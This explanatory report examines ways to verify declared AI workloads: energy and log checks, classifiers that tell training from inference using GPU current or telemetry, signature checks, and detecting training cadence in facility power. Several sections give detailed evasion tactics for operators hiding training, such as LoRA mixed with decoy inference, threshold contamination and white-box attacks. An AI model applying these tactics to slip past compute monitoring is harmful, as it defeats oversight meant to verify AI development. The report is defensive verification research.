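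This test would suit accelerators that the operator declares idle. On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, 60 GB of test data would leave only about 20 GB for hidden work. The test would be much less practical on chips serving a large model, since the model needs the memory. The other three puzzles can run on busy chips, but when run continuously, they raised power consumption, took up memory and slowed normal inference. The verifier would have to include this extra power in its prediction of the meter reading.

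Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and report no false-alarm or detection rates. They describe the tests as indicators, not cryptographic proof. Another machine might answer on the chip's behalf. Their method can tell GPU models apart by small differences in rounding, but not two GPUs of the same model. Cankaya suggests that a probe close to the server might catch answers from elsewhere, because reading local memory takes up to about 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated this for the memory of two neighboring servers.

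In principle, the step-by-step puzzle could also give some information about the clock speed, since each step takes a certain number of clock cycles. But an operator could speed up the clock when a puzzle arrives and slow it down afterwards.

### What a replayed or invented log would have to match

Replayed telemetry would be hard to detect if the verifier had nothing to compare it with. If the verifier has an independent meter, the replayed power readings must match the building's present electricity use, hour by hour, to avoid detection. An operator could try to make the power use of its hidden work follow the recording, but this would restrict when the work could run and how much power it could use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* applies a finer version of this check to the current flowing into a single GPU.

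To check for invented job logs, Cankaya's system uses devices on the network links that hash the passing data and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it, and logs which jobs it belonged to. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data inside a secure room at the facility. Machines there repeat the logged job and check that it produces the same output.

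An operator that made up the log afterwards would have to invent jobs that reproduce the traffic it had already sent. If it can't supply matching data, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the repeated job gives a different result, the cause could be a false log, a wrong entry, such as an incorrect batch size, or a technical fault, so the parties would have to investigate.

The log would also have to account for the metered energy. If an operator invented inference jobs to explain electricity it used for training, re-running those jobs would show how much energy they need, and the total would have to match the meter reading within the remaining uncertainty.

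An accurate log can still omit work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator could condense a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its physical signature. Re-running the logged work would then confirm every entry, but the operator could use the saved time for work that isn't in the log.

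## Telling training from inference at the chip's power cable

Energy totals help a verifier judge how much computation ran. Two studies in 2026 tested whether a program can also identify the kind of computation from patterns in a chip's power draw and other readings. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current in a GPU's supply cable. Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chip's own sensors.

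### How training shows up in the current

In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues recorded GPU power every tenth of a second during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The GPU drew high power for a short time during the forward pass, while the backward pass lasted longer and its power varied more.

Inference can also make a chip's power rise and fall regularly. The chip first reads the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, which draws high power. It then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decoding, which draws less power because it is limited by memory speed. Wang and colleagues saw repeated swings between the two phases as groups of requests began and ended together. A verifier therefore can't treat a regular rise and fall in power as proof of training.

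The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic doesn't reliably distinguish training from other work either. Rahman and Tajdari measured this balance on an H100 for 286 configurations of non-training work, and 101 fell within the range typical of training.

The clearest sign of training is the quieter signal during the optimizer update, when the chip mostly moves data. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on the cost of training reasoning models, estimates the length of the update for Adam, a widely used optimizer, as

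$$T_{\text{update}} \approx \frac{N}{n} \cdot \frac{18}{B},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of chips that share them, $B$ the memory bandwidth of one chip in bytes per second, and 18 the bytes moved per parameter. An H200 can move about 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so updating a model with 8 billion parameters on one chip would take roughly 30 milliseconds. That is a small part of a training step. When Braga and colleagues trained language models on four A100s, the update and the synchronization between chips together took 3–11% of each step.

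### From a recording to a label

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current's magnetic field. The probe doesn't respond to steady current, so it can't replace an energy meter. They took ten million samples a second for five seconds at a time while one H200 ran 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

They recorded each model during inference and during three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of parameters; and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several batches before each update. They made ten recordings of each combination and ten of each of 25 non-AI workloads (including an idle chip), for a total of 930.

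They calculated 30 numbers, called features, from each recording. Most describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and the others describe its pattern over time, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None depends on the absolute strength of the signal, so the classifier can't learn that high power means training.

The classifier is a two-stage random forest. A decision tree sorts recordings by a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and a random forest combines the votes of hundreds of trees, each built from a different random sample of labeled examples. The first forest separates AI work from everything else, and the second labels the AI work as training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari use the same design because a single classifier could split its votes between training and inference and wrongly label AI work as non-AI.

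Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on language models absent from its training data, and it labeled 97% of recordings correctly. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still around 95% with about 38,000 samples a second instead of ten million, because nearly all of the AI signal lies below 20 kHz.

The inference recordings cover only prefill, but a chatbot spends much of its time decoding. Decoding and the optimizer update are both limited by memory speed, so a chip that switches from prefill to decoding might produce a drop in power that resembles an update. We can't tell from the study how often this would cause a false alarm.

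### Four disguises and what they cost

Gargiulo and Kulp then took the operator's side and made 680 more recordings in which they tried to make training look like inference. The next table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected. For the first results column, the classifier learned only from examples of ordinary work. For the second, they "hardened" it by adding examples of the three disguises not under test. The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models. The last column, based on four models, gives the loss of training speed compared with undisguised full fine-tuning.

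| Disguise | Caught, ordinary examples only | Caught, hardened | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The LoRA disguise is the hardest to catch because LoRA updates few parameters, so the update finishes quickly. It takes up only about 1% of the five-second recording, too little to change features calculated over the whole recording.

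The researchers therefore added a rule that searches for a single brief dip. Let $e$ be the strength of the signal, measured every half a millisecond, and $\bar{e}_{20}$ its average over 20 milliseconds. The depth of the deepest dip is

$$d = 1 - \frac{\min_t \bar{e}_{20}(t)}{\text{median}(e)}.$$

A steady signal gives a depth near zero. Recordings of the LoRA disguise had a median depth of about 0.68, meaning the signal briefly fell to about a third of its usual strength. The rule changes a recording's label from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and consists mostly of low frequencies. The frequency condition excludes moments when the chip was merely idle. With this rule, the hardened classifier caught 98–100% of recordings of the LoRA disguise.

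That result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed the rule specifically for this disguise. They also set the depth threshold so that the rule would cause no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points in two of the three classifier versions.

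The loss of speed is an obstacle to an operator in a hurry. Suppose the operator of the example facility secretly trained a model instead of running any of the declared inference, at the same $5.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations a month. Without a disguise, the training run would reach $10^{26}$ operations in 19 months. If the measured losses also applied to a run of that size, it would take 27 months with the disguise that slows training least and more than five years with the one that slows it most. Even the smallest loss is larger than the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state might accept.

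Another drawback for the operator is that LoRA restricts which parameters can change, so it is better suited to adapting a finished model than to training a new one. Gargiulo and Kulp call the search for disguises without this restriction an important next step.

### The same task with the chip's own telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine signals once a second, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic to and from the chip. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, and 421 of the runs were disguised training. Their classifier uses 166 features, usually calculated over 30 seconds.

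Over the whole collection, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When it was built from eight of the nine GPU models, its accuracy on the remaining model was at least 99.4%. But a classifier built from a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data center chips, so the examples must come from varied hardware.

The researchers developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds. In each round, they designed disguises to evade the current classifier, then rebuilt it with examples of those disguises added. The rebuilt classifier caught every disguise it had examples of, including some that had almost always worked before. One of these manipulated the chip's utilization, and an early version of the classifier caught it only 6% of the time.

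In the last round, a white-box attack, the operator's side knew exactly how the classifier worked. LoRA mixed with inference was again the hardest case. The classifier caught 42.6% of it when trained on examples of the other disguises but not this one.

Gargiulo and Kulp compare that figure with their own 48–88% and suggest that the probe's faster sampling makes such disguises harder. This may be true, but the two attacks weren't equally strong. Rahman and Tajdari designed theirs with knowledge of the classifier, and nothing in Gargiulo and Kulp's account indicates that they did the same.

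### What holding out a disguise tests

A classifier's score depends on which recordings the researchers hold out of its training data for the test. If they hold out random recordings, the training data probably includes very similar ones. If they hold out all the recordings of one language model, the score shows whether the method works on a model the verifier has never recorded. Holding out a class of disguise shows how the classifier might perform when an operator invents a disguise the verifier did not anticipate.

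The last test is usually the hardest. Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened classifier caught the LoRA disguise on unfamiliar models 86–100% of the time when it had been trained on the disguise with other models. When the disguise was new, it caught it only 48–88% of the time, even though it had been trained on the models. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the average across the 20 held-out families was 92.2%, with 15 at 90% or more and the other five at 87%, 87%, 80%, 59% and 43%.

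Average accuracy across disguises is of limited use to a verifier because the operator chooses which disguise to use. An operator that knows the results would choose the one that scored 43%, and adding a dozen easy disguises to the test would raise the average without making that one any easier to detect. A low score on one held-out disguise is therefore better evidence of how well a treaty could be verified than a high average.

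The 42.6% detection rate is an average of three variants, so the classifier may catch one variant nearly always and miss another all month. If each 30-second window instead had an independent 42.6% chance of detection, the rate would still be valuable, because a month of training would raise thousands of alarms. The 48–88% range could likewise mean that the method fails persistently on certain models.

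A large facility would also produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows that contained no training. At that rate, an honest operator of the example facility, with 10,000 accelerators and 2,880 windows per chip each day, would face about 880,000 flags a day. The verifier would have to combine results from many windows before investigating, but combining them works poorly if the false alarms come from one kind of permitted work that runs all day.

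*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a case in which hardening a classifier made it more sensitive to hidden training but useless for an operator that declares prefill. An ordinary and a hardened version were built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested on new recordings from an H200. Both versions caught all the undisguised training and raised no alarm on decoding. The hardened version also caught a run in which training and inference shared the chip, while the ordinary version missed all of it. However, the hardened version labeled every window of prefill as training, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary version.

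Some of this may be due to differences in equipment. The new recordings used a lower sampling rate and different filtering. Even on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, the rebuilt classifier reached 91% accuracy instead of 97%. The new workloads also used a far smaller language model. But a verifier would face similar differences between its test laboratory and an operator's site.

### Cheap telemetry or an independent probe

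The table compares the two methods as a verifier might use them.

| | Chip telemetry | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Signals | Nine | One |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million |
| Hardware tested | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 |
| New equipment | None for the readings, but secure hardware to protect them | A probe and recorder for each chip |
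| Main weakness | The operator can forge it | It needs access to every server |

Telemetry needs no extra instruments, and because it includes several signals, an operator that disguises its power use may still reveal training through memory use or data traffic. But the operator can forge telemetry, so the 98.2% figure applies to a dishonest data center owner only with a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors, a signed channel that rejects replayed data, and an attested copy of the monitoring program.

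Rahman's next project is meant to address this weakness. Its Manifund funding page, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, describes a plan to repeat the experiments with a current probe, magnetic and temperature sensors, a thermal camera and microphones.

The budget on that page includes $150 for a Rogowski coil. At that price, coils for all 10,000 accelerators in the example would cost $1.5 million, about as much as 50 H100s at the replacement cost that Baker and colleagues assume. The recorders, sealed enclosures and inspections would probably cost more. At two bytes per sample, recording every chip at full speed would produce 200 gigabytes of data a second. Sampling each chip 38,000 times a second would reduce this to less than one gigabyte a second but make the results slightly less accurate.

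Outside readings can also expose activity that GPU telemetry leaves out. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test, the parts of the desktop computer other than the GPU drew 68–80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work. They drew 180–230 W during several kinds of disguised training, because the disguise kept the CPU busy. The GPU's own power reading did not show this increase.

A verifier could save money by probing only some of the chips, but the operator would see which ones and could train on the others. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests publishing the detection method while keeping the times and places of measurement secret. To surprise the operator, the verifier would have to fit probes to all the servers or be able to move the probes without warning. Metering the whole building would not require access to each chip, but the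 signals of many chips would overlap.

### Large clusters and operators that adapt

Neither study covers the kind of training run that would most concern an agreement. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight in a single server, while a frontier run may occupy thousands of servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to detect because their chips communicate so much. Their classifier caught at least 99.6% of training disguised across several GPUs, even when it was trained without examples of the disguise. That is encouraging, but the links between servers work differently from those inside one.

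The optimizer update may also become harder to see in a large cluster. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, describes how engineers split the optimizer's stored data among many chips to save memory. This increases $n$ in the formula from *RPEG* and shortens the update. For a model with 70 billion parameters shared among 1,000 H200s, the update would take about a quarter of a millisecond. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule averages the signal over 20 milliseconds, so the dip would almost disappear. The chips would still pause to exchange gradients, which might give a classifier another sign of training, but the single-chip recordings contain no such pauses.

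The optimizer matters too. *DMuon* (2026) describes how to run the Muon optimizer efficiently on many chips. Muon's updates consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, so they may not produce the dip in power that Gargiulo and Kulp rely on. An engineer might choose Muon for reasons unrelated to concealment.

It is also unclear how well the methods would work against an operator that keeps adapting. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four fixed disguises. Rahman and Tajdari let both sides respond to each other, but they ran only one white-box round and used standard training software without rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chip. They leave open whether repeated white-box rounds would make the classifier stronger or whether an operator with full knowledge of it could always evade it.

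Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box attack a disaster scenario, comparable to an operator stealing the classifier from the regulator. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* disputes this, arguing that two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector, so the operator would know from the start how it works. The argument is convincing for treaties, where it makes the 43% result more relevant than the 98.2% average. A cloud company that monitors its customers could keep its classifier secret, so the average is more informative there.

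According to the post, slower training also may not do much to deter a state or group with non-economic motives, which may be willing to pay and wait. The delay would still give the verifier more time to find the training by other means. The verifier also may not need to anticipate every disguise, because it could flag any current that differs from recordings of the declared work.

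## Checking a chip's current against recordings of its declared work

Scher and Thiergart proposed flagging any readings that differ from recordings of the declared work. Tom Kimpson named this method the signature check and tested it on a GPU in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

### How the check works

Scher and Thiergart see two advantages in comparing a chip's current with recordings of its declared work, rather than using a classifier that a verifier builds in its own laboratory. The recordings come from the operator's own chips, software and AI models, and hidden work is harder to disguise because it has to resemble the specific work the operator declared.

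During their temporary access to the code, inspectors would confirm, for example, that 128 H100s were running a certain language model in a certain number format. At the same time, they would record the chips' power use, network traffic or both. They would ask to see the code again if the readings changed noticeably or the operator introduced a new kind of work.

Scher and Thiergart expect a chip's activity to look much the same whether a model answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so the operator wouldn't have to reveal sensitive prompts. The code is more of a concern, and they suggest inspectors could live on site, with limited contact with their home country, until the secrets they had seen were out of date. The recordings might also need protection, since in *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) worked out details of AI models' internal structure from a GPU's power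 and temperature readings.

Baker and colleagues describe a variant based on chip-hours. The verifier counts the hours chips were active, then subtracts those whose power or traffic pattern matches a job it has already verified, for example by re-execution. It would learn the expected patterns by running the jobs on its own secured chips or by modeling them. Inspectors then wouldn't have to record anything in the operator's halls, but the patterns would have to carry over from one set of chips to another, and a hidden backdoor in the verifier's chips could distort them. The variant could also support the estimates of chip-hours, because if an operator ran a declared job faster than the verifier assumed was possible, the new method might produce an unfamiliar pattern.

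An alarm from a signature check indicates undeclared work, while an alarm from a classifier trained on examples indicates training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time and a classifier raised no alarm. The signature check also flagged every part of a run that went through all the steps of training but discarded the changes to the model. A higher score on the signature check doesn't make training more likely, so its alarm is only a reason to investigate.

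The check also can't detect when an operator does more of the declared work than it reported. Undeclared inference with a declared model would look normal, and the verifier would have to find it through energy totals and job logs.

### The experiment on one H200

Kimpson found no earlier test of a signature check that used sensors outside the chip. Researchers had identified programs on supercomputers by their power use, but assumed that the operator was not trying to hide anything.

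The experiment measured the current in a single H200's supply cable about 200,000 times a second, using a probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used. It produced 23.4 hours of recordings from 62 runs. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of the model in the example facility. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling. Kimpson also recorded undisguised training and five kinds of disguise: alternating training with inference, running the two side by side, varying the timing of training steps, padding them, and capping the chip's power.

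A program divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, none of which depended on the strength of the signal. It then scored the windows with an isolation forest, a collection of 500 decision trees that looks for unusual data. Each tree repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random feature. Unusual windows tend to end up alone after only a few splits. The score of a window $x$ is

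$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{d}(x)/c},$$

where $\bar{d}(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and $c$ is the number expected for ordinary data. The fewer splits a window needs, the closer its score is to 1.

Kimpson built the forest from 680 windows of declared work, just under an hour in total, and included no recordings of training. Kimpson then used another 340 windows of decoding and idling, recorded on a different day, to set the alarm threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of these windows exceeded. The two sets of recordings together form the reference. During monitoring, a new window started every second, and the program raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

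The check flagged every window in which training ran beside inference and at least 99.9% of windows with each of the other disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It still detected all 188 when Kimpson changed the number of flagged windows needed for an alarm, or set the threshold at levels exceeded by 1% to 10% of the windows used to calibrate it.

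The false-alarm result is less certain than it looks because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour decoding. The monitor raised no alarms during decoding, but with so little data, the true false-alarm rate during decoding could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prefill.

All 188 episodes also used the same disguise, alternating training with inference. The results for the other four disguises come from recordings that Kimpson already had while developing the method, so they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on new data. The five disguises did not include LoRA mixed with inference, which was the hardest for earlier classifiers to detect.

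### A thin margin between declared and hidden work

Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and undeclared non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlap only because the first window of each decoding run scored unusually high.

The hidden training that most resembled declared work ran alongside inference, and its lowest score was 0.658. The threshold was 0.629, but Kimpson estimated that chance differences in the recordings could have put it as high as 0.641, which would leave a margin of 0.017. An operator that could test its disguises against the check might be able to close such a small gap, but nobody has tried this yet.

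The recording equipment also adds uncertainty because it had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record correctly, which can appear in the data as false low-frequency signals. This made little difference during training, when the current was large, but when the chip was idle, the false signals could have had up to 13 times the variance of the real ones. The idle recordings helped set the threshold, so a different recorder might have led to a different threshold.

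### Missing and contaminated recordings

The next table shows what happened on the test day when Kimpson left declared work out of the reference.

| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, prefill, idling | Decoding, idling | 0.629 | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decoding | Decoding | 0.569 | 164 of 188 episodes began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
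| Decoding | Decoding, idling | 0.786 | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

When the reference recordings contained only decoding, idling looked like undeclared work. A monitor that is almost always in alarm is useless, but the verifier can immediately see that something is wrong. Kimpson calls this a loud failure.

The last row shows a silent failure. The forest was fitted without recordings of an idle chip, so the idle windows in the threshold recordings scored very high. This pushed the threshold above their scores, and also above the scores of training workloads. To the verifier, this monitor would look slightly better than the working one because it raised no false alarms.

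An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training a model while the verifier records. It doesn't take much training to spoil the threshold. If the recording has $n$ windows of declared work and the verifier lets a fraction $\alpha$ of all windows exceed the threshold, then $k$ windows of training can fill that fraction by themselves once

$$\frac{k}{n+k} \ge \alpha, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \ge \frac{\alpha\, n}{1-\alpha}.$$

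With 340 windows and an $\alpha$ of 5%, this works out to 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training in a recording of almost half an hour. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, the monitor stopped detecting the hidden run closest to declared work. A verifier could choose an $\alpha$ of 1% to reduce false alarms, but then four windows would be enough.

If the recordings used to build the forest include training, however, the forest learns to treat it as normal. When fifty windows of full fine-tuning (about four minutes) made up 7% of these recordings, the monitor missed all the full fine-tuning in a separate run but still caught all the LoRA training. Hiding the training run beside inference took far more contamination. The median detection rate reached zero only when training made up 60% of the recordings.

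### Making a recording the verifier can trust

Since a minute or two of training can spoil the threshold, inspectors have to watch the recording closely. Reading the code is not enough if the operator can run something else, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code the chips are running. Re-execution can confirm that the declared job ran, but it can't rule out a second job beside it. Inspectors could fill the chip's spare memory with test data during the recording, as Monfared and colleagues did, to leave less room for a second model. Nobody has tested whether this would change the signature.

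Arms control experts have faced a similar problem. One way to verify a nuclear warhead is to compare it with a template, which is a warhead known to be real. Kimpson notes that the hard part is proving that the template is authentic.

The recording should also cover several days. A reference that Kimpson built from ten windows of a single decoding run flagged 29% of the decoding recorded on other days. This was partly because the reference was so short, since it also flagged 11% of the rest of its own run. The full reference, which drew on several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decoding windows, each the first window of a run. Idling was less consistent. The full reference flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day but 9% on the day after.

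Both parts of the reference should include recordings of every declared workload. When Kimpson left out prefill, the check flagged all of it. With prefill included, the check flagged 1 of 170 windows, but it had learned from those same windows. One forest could cover prefill, decoding and idling, so the verifier doesn't need a separate detector for each.

Even with careful recordings, a monitor may raise no alarm either because the operator is complying or because the monitor has failed. The verifier can test the monitor with a positive control, a known training job run deliberately to see whether the monitor flags it. The faulty monitor in the last row of the table flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training, so a single control would have exposed it.

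However, an easy control can give false reassurance. After 18 windows of training had spoiled the threshold, the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of undisguised training but missed all of the training that ran beside inference. A LoRA control also would not have revealed the problem in the forest that had learned to accept full fine-tuning. The verifier therefore needs several kinds of control, including some that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training it hopes to catch. Needing examples of disguised training to test the check weakens one of the method's main attractions, which is that the verifier can build the check without them.

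### Many models and changing demand

The example facility would be a fairly easy case, because it declares only one language model and idle time. Scher and Thiergart expect that most AI chips will run a small number of popular models, so a limited set of recordings could cover most of their work. They leave open how finely the verifier must divide that work, such as whether running the same model on 16 chips instead of 128 needs a separate recording.

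Each new model or major software change could require another visit from inspectors, with access to the code. Kimpson did not test how the effort of recording grows with the number of workloads. A longer list of workloads could also make hidden training easier to disguise, because a forest trained to accept more varied work may also accept more work that is not on the list, and the margin of 0.017 leaves little room for that.

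Changing demand is a problem even with one model. Kimpson recorded prefill and decoding separately, but a commercial service usually does both at once because it adds new requests to the current batch as they arrive. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, measured this kind of service on A100s and H100s. The chips' power depended mostly on how many requests were active and whether any were in prefill. For each combination of model and hardware setup, the researchers sorted the power readings into 8 to 12 levels, from idle to full load.

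Reference recordings for a real service would have to cover light, medium and heavy traffic, with different mixes of prefill and decoding. If the inspectors recorded only on a quiet morning, the evening peak might set off false alarms across the facility.

Simulation could reduce how much a verifier needs to record. Wilkins and colleagues built a program that learns from measured power and predicts how power would change under new traffic, with a median energy error below 5% for most setups. But it produces only four values a second, while the signature check uses 200,000 samples a second, so such simulations can't replace the recordings. A verifier could still use them to decide which traffic levels to record.

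### One chip's recording on another chip

A verifier would save a lot of work if it could record a few chips and use those recordings to check every chip in the facility. Kimpson recorded and monitored the same chip, so the experiment doesn't show whether recordings of one chip can be used to check another.

Chips of the same model don't behave identically. *GEM* (2026) reports a long-term study of three types of AI chip running language models. Speed differences between supposedly identical chips grew with batch size, and the same chips remained the fastest and slowest. *PRISM* (2025) measured timing differences among more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs and identified changing clock speeds as one cause. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), measurements on a single H100 or H200 varied by less than 5% over time, but the differences between chips were noticeable. These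 studies measured speed and power rather than the features in Kimpson's check, but a chip that runs slightly faster will also have a slightly different rhythm in its current.

Classifiers seem to work despite differences between chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a classifier built with examples from one type of data center GPU was consistently over 90% accurate on the others. When the examples included the type of GPU being tested, it identified all ordinary runs correctly. But a signature check may be more sensitive to small differences between chips, because it has to recognize one particular job rather than just distinguish training from other work.

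Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026) found in *PACER* that even a single AMD MI300X chip can run the same work differently from one moment to the next, particularly during prefill. The chip's power control adjusts the clock no more than once every few milliseconds, but the work can change within microseconds. Power briefly exceeds the chip's limit, the control lowers the clock, and the next identical calculation runs at a different speed. Limiting the maximum clock speed made the chip more consistent and improved performance on the AI workloads tested. A verifier could ask operators to adopt such a limit, which would make signatures more stable and reduce the uncertainty about energy per operation.

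If signatures don't carry over between chips, the verifier would have to record every accelerator. Kimpson's reference used 1,020 windows, or 85 minutes of recording. Recording all 10,000 accelerators in the example for that long would take about 14,000 chip-hours, only 0.2% of the facility's monthly capacity, and the verifier could record them all at the same time. Supervising the recordings would be much harder, because inspectors would have to make sure that none of the 10,000 chips spent even 90 seconds training.

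One false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling becomes about 14,000 a day across 5,000 idle accelerators, so counting individual alarms would not work at that scale, as with a classifier. The share of time in alarm is more useful. On the test day, the idle chip was in alarm for at most about 0.1% of the time, which would leave around five of the 5,000 in alarm at any moment. A hidden training run on several hundred chips would be easy to distinguish from that, unless something such as a software update had changed the current of every chip at once.

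The experiment also did not test whether one probe could monitor several GPUs. The verifier would therefore need a probe on each of the 10,000 supply cables unless it could recognize training in the combined power of many machines.

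## Finding training in the power draw of a whole data center

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a detector that looks for the regular cadence of training iterations in readings from one meter on a building's power supply, and tests the detector against operators who try to hide that cadence. The researchers simulated all the power traces because they had no recordings from a real facility.

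### Why training makes a building's power rise and fall

In a large training run, no chip can begin the next step until the chips have combined their gradients, so thousands of them compute and pause in sync. Engineers overlap some of this communication with computation, but most runs still pause at the end of each step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a chip's power can be close to its maximum during computation and close to idle during communication. A single job can use more than 100,000 chips, and in extreme cases the power of one data center swings by tens of megawatts.

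Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a model of this pattern to study its effects on the electricity grid. In their model, iteration $i$ lasts

$$T_i = \frac{1}{f_0\,(1+\xi_i)},$$

where $f_0$ is the run's usual cadence in cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) and $\xi_i$ is a random variation, typically about 10%. The cadence is between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, depending on factors such as the AI model and the batch size. Power is high for 55–80% of each cycle and about 30% lower for the rest.

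Each of the 5,000 busy accelerators in the example facility draws 800 W above idle, so a 30% dip in that 800 W is 240 W per chip. If they all trained one model, the building's power would fall and rise by 1.2 MW about once a second.

Inference has no such shared rhythm. The batch changes at every step, so the length of a step varies, and separate copies of the model run independently. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronized servers, which makes the fluctuations smaller. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create the repeated swings that training causes across a facility.

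Suppose the 5,000 busy chips sit in 625 servers of eight, and each server's power varies at random by the same 240 W per chip, or 1.92 kW. Independent variations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of servers:

$$1.92 \text{ kW} \times \sqrt{625} = 48 \text{ kW}.$$

That is 4% of the swing from training, and it covers a wide range of frequencies instead of a narrow one.

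The building's electrical equipment removes fast changes but leaves the slower rhythm of training. A server's power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the grid's alternating current, so a change in the facility's power takes at least about 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026). This would remove most of the fine detail that a probe on a chip's cable records. The chips switch at slightly different moments, but *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes differences of only milliseconds, far too short to blur a one-second cycle.

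### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm of a real training run varies. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from seconds to hours. The simplest way to find a steady rhythm is to split the power trace into its frequencies and look for a sharp peak, but over five minutes a real run's peak may move across so many frequencies that it no longer stands out.

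The researchers added this drift to Ko and Zhu's model and used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a moving peak. It has four steps:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and calculate the strength $S$ of the power variations at each frequency in each frame. The search covers 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Compare each frequency with the median $\tilde{S}$ of its own frame. The contrast is $L = \ln(S/\tilde{S})$, so a change that strengthens all frequencies equally has no effect.
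3. Choose one frequency per frame so that the total contrast is as high as possible, with a penalty for each move to a neighboring frequency. The result is the best slowly moving path.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score is above a threshold.

If $k_j$ is the number of the chosen frequency in frame $j$, the score is

$$V = \frac{1}{36} \max_{k_1,\dots,k_{36}} \left[\, \sum_{j=1}^{36} L_{k_j,\,j} \;-\; \sum_{j=2}^{36} |k_j - k_{j-1}| \,\right].$$

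Each move of one frequency lowers a path's score by one. Because the contrast is a natural logarithm, a move raises the score within a single frame only if the signal at the new frequency is at least 2.7 times as strong as at the old one. A path that follows a real cadence can still score well after such moves, while a path through random noise loses points either by jumping or by staying where the signal is weak. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the detector its name, finds the best of the $23^{36}$ possible paths without trying them one by one.

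The detector will find a best path even in pure noise, so it needs a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of simulated traces with inference as the main workload exceeded it. These traces also included a few small training and fine-tuning jobs, since a data center rarely runs only one kind of work. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

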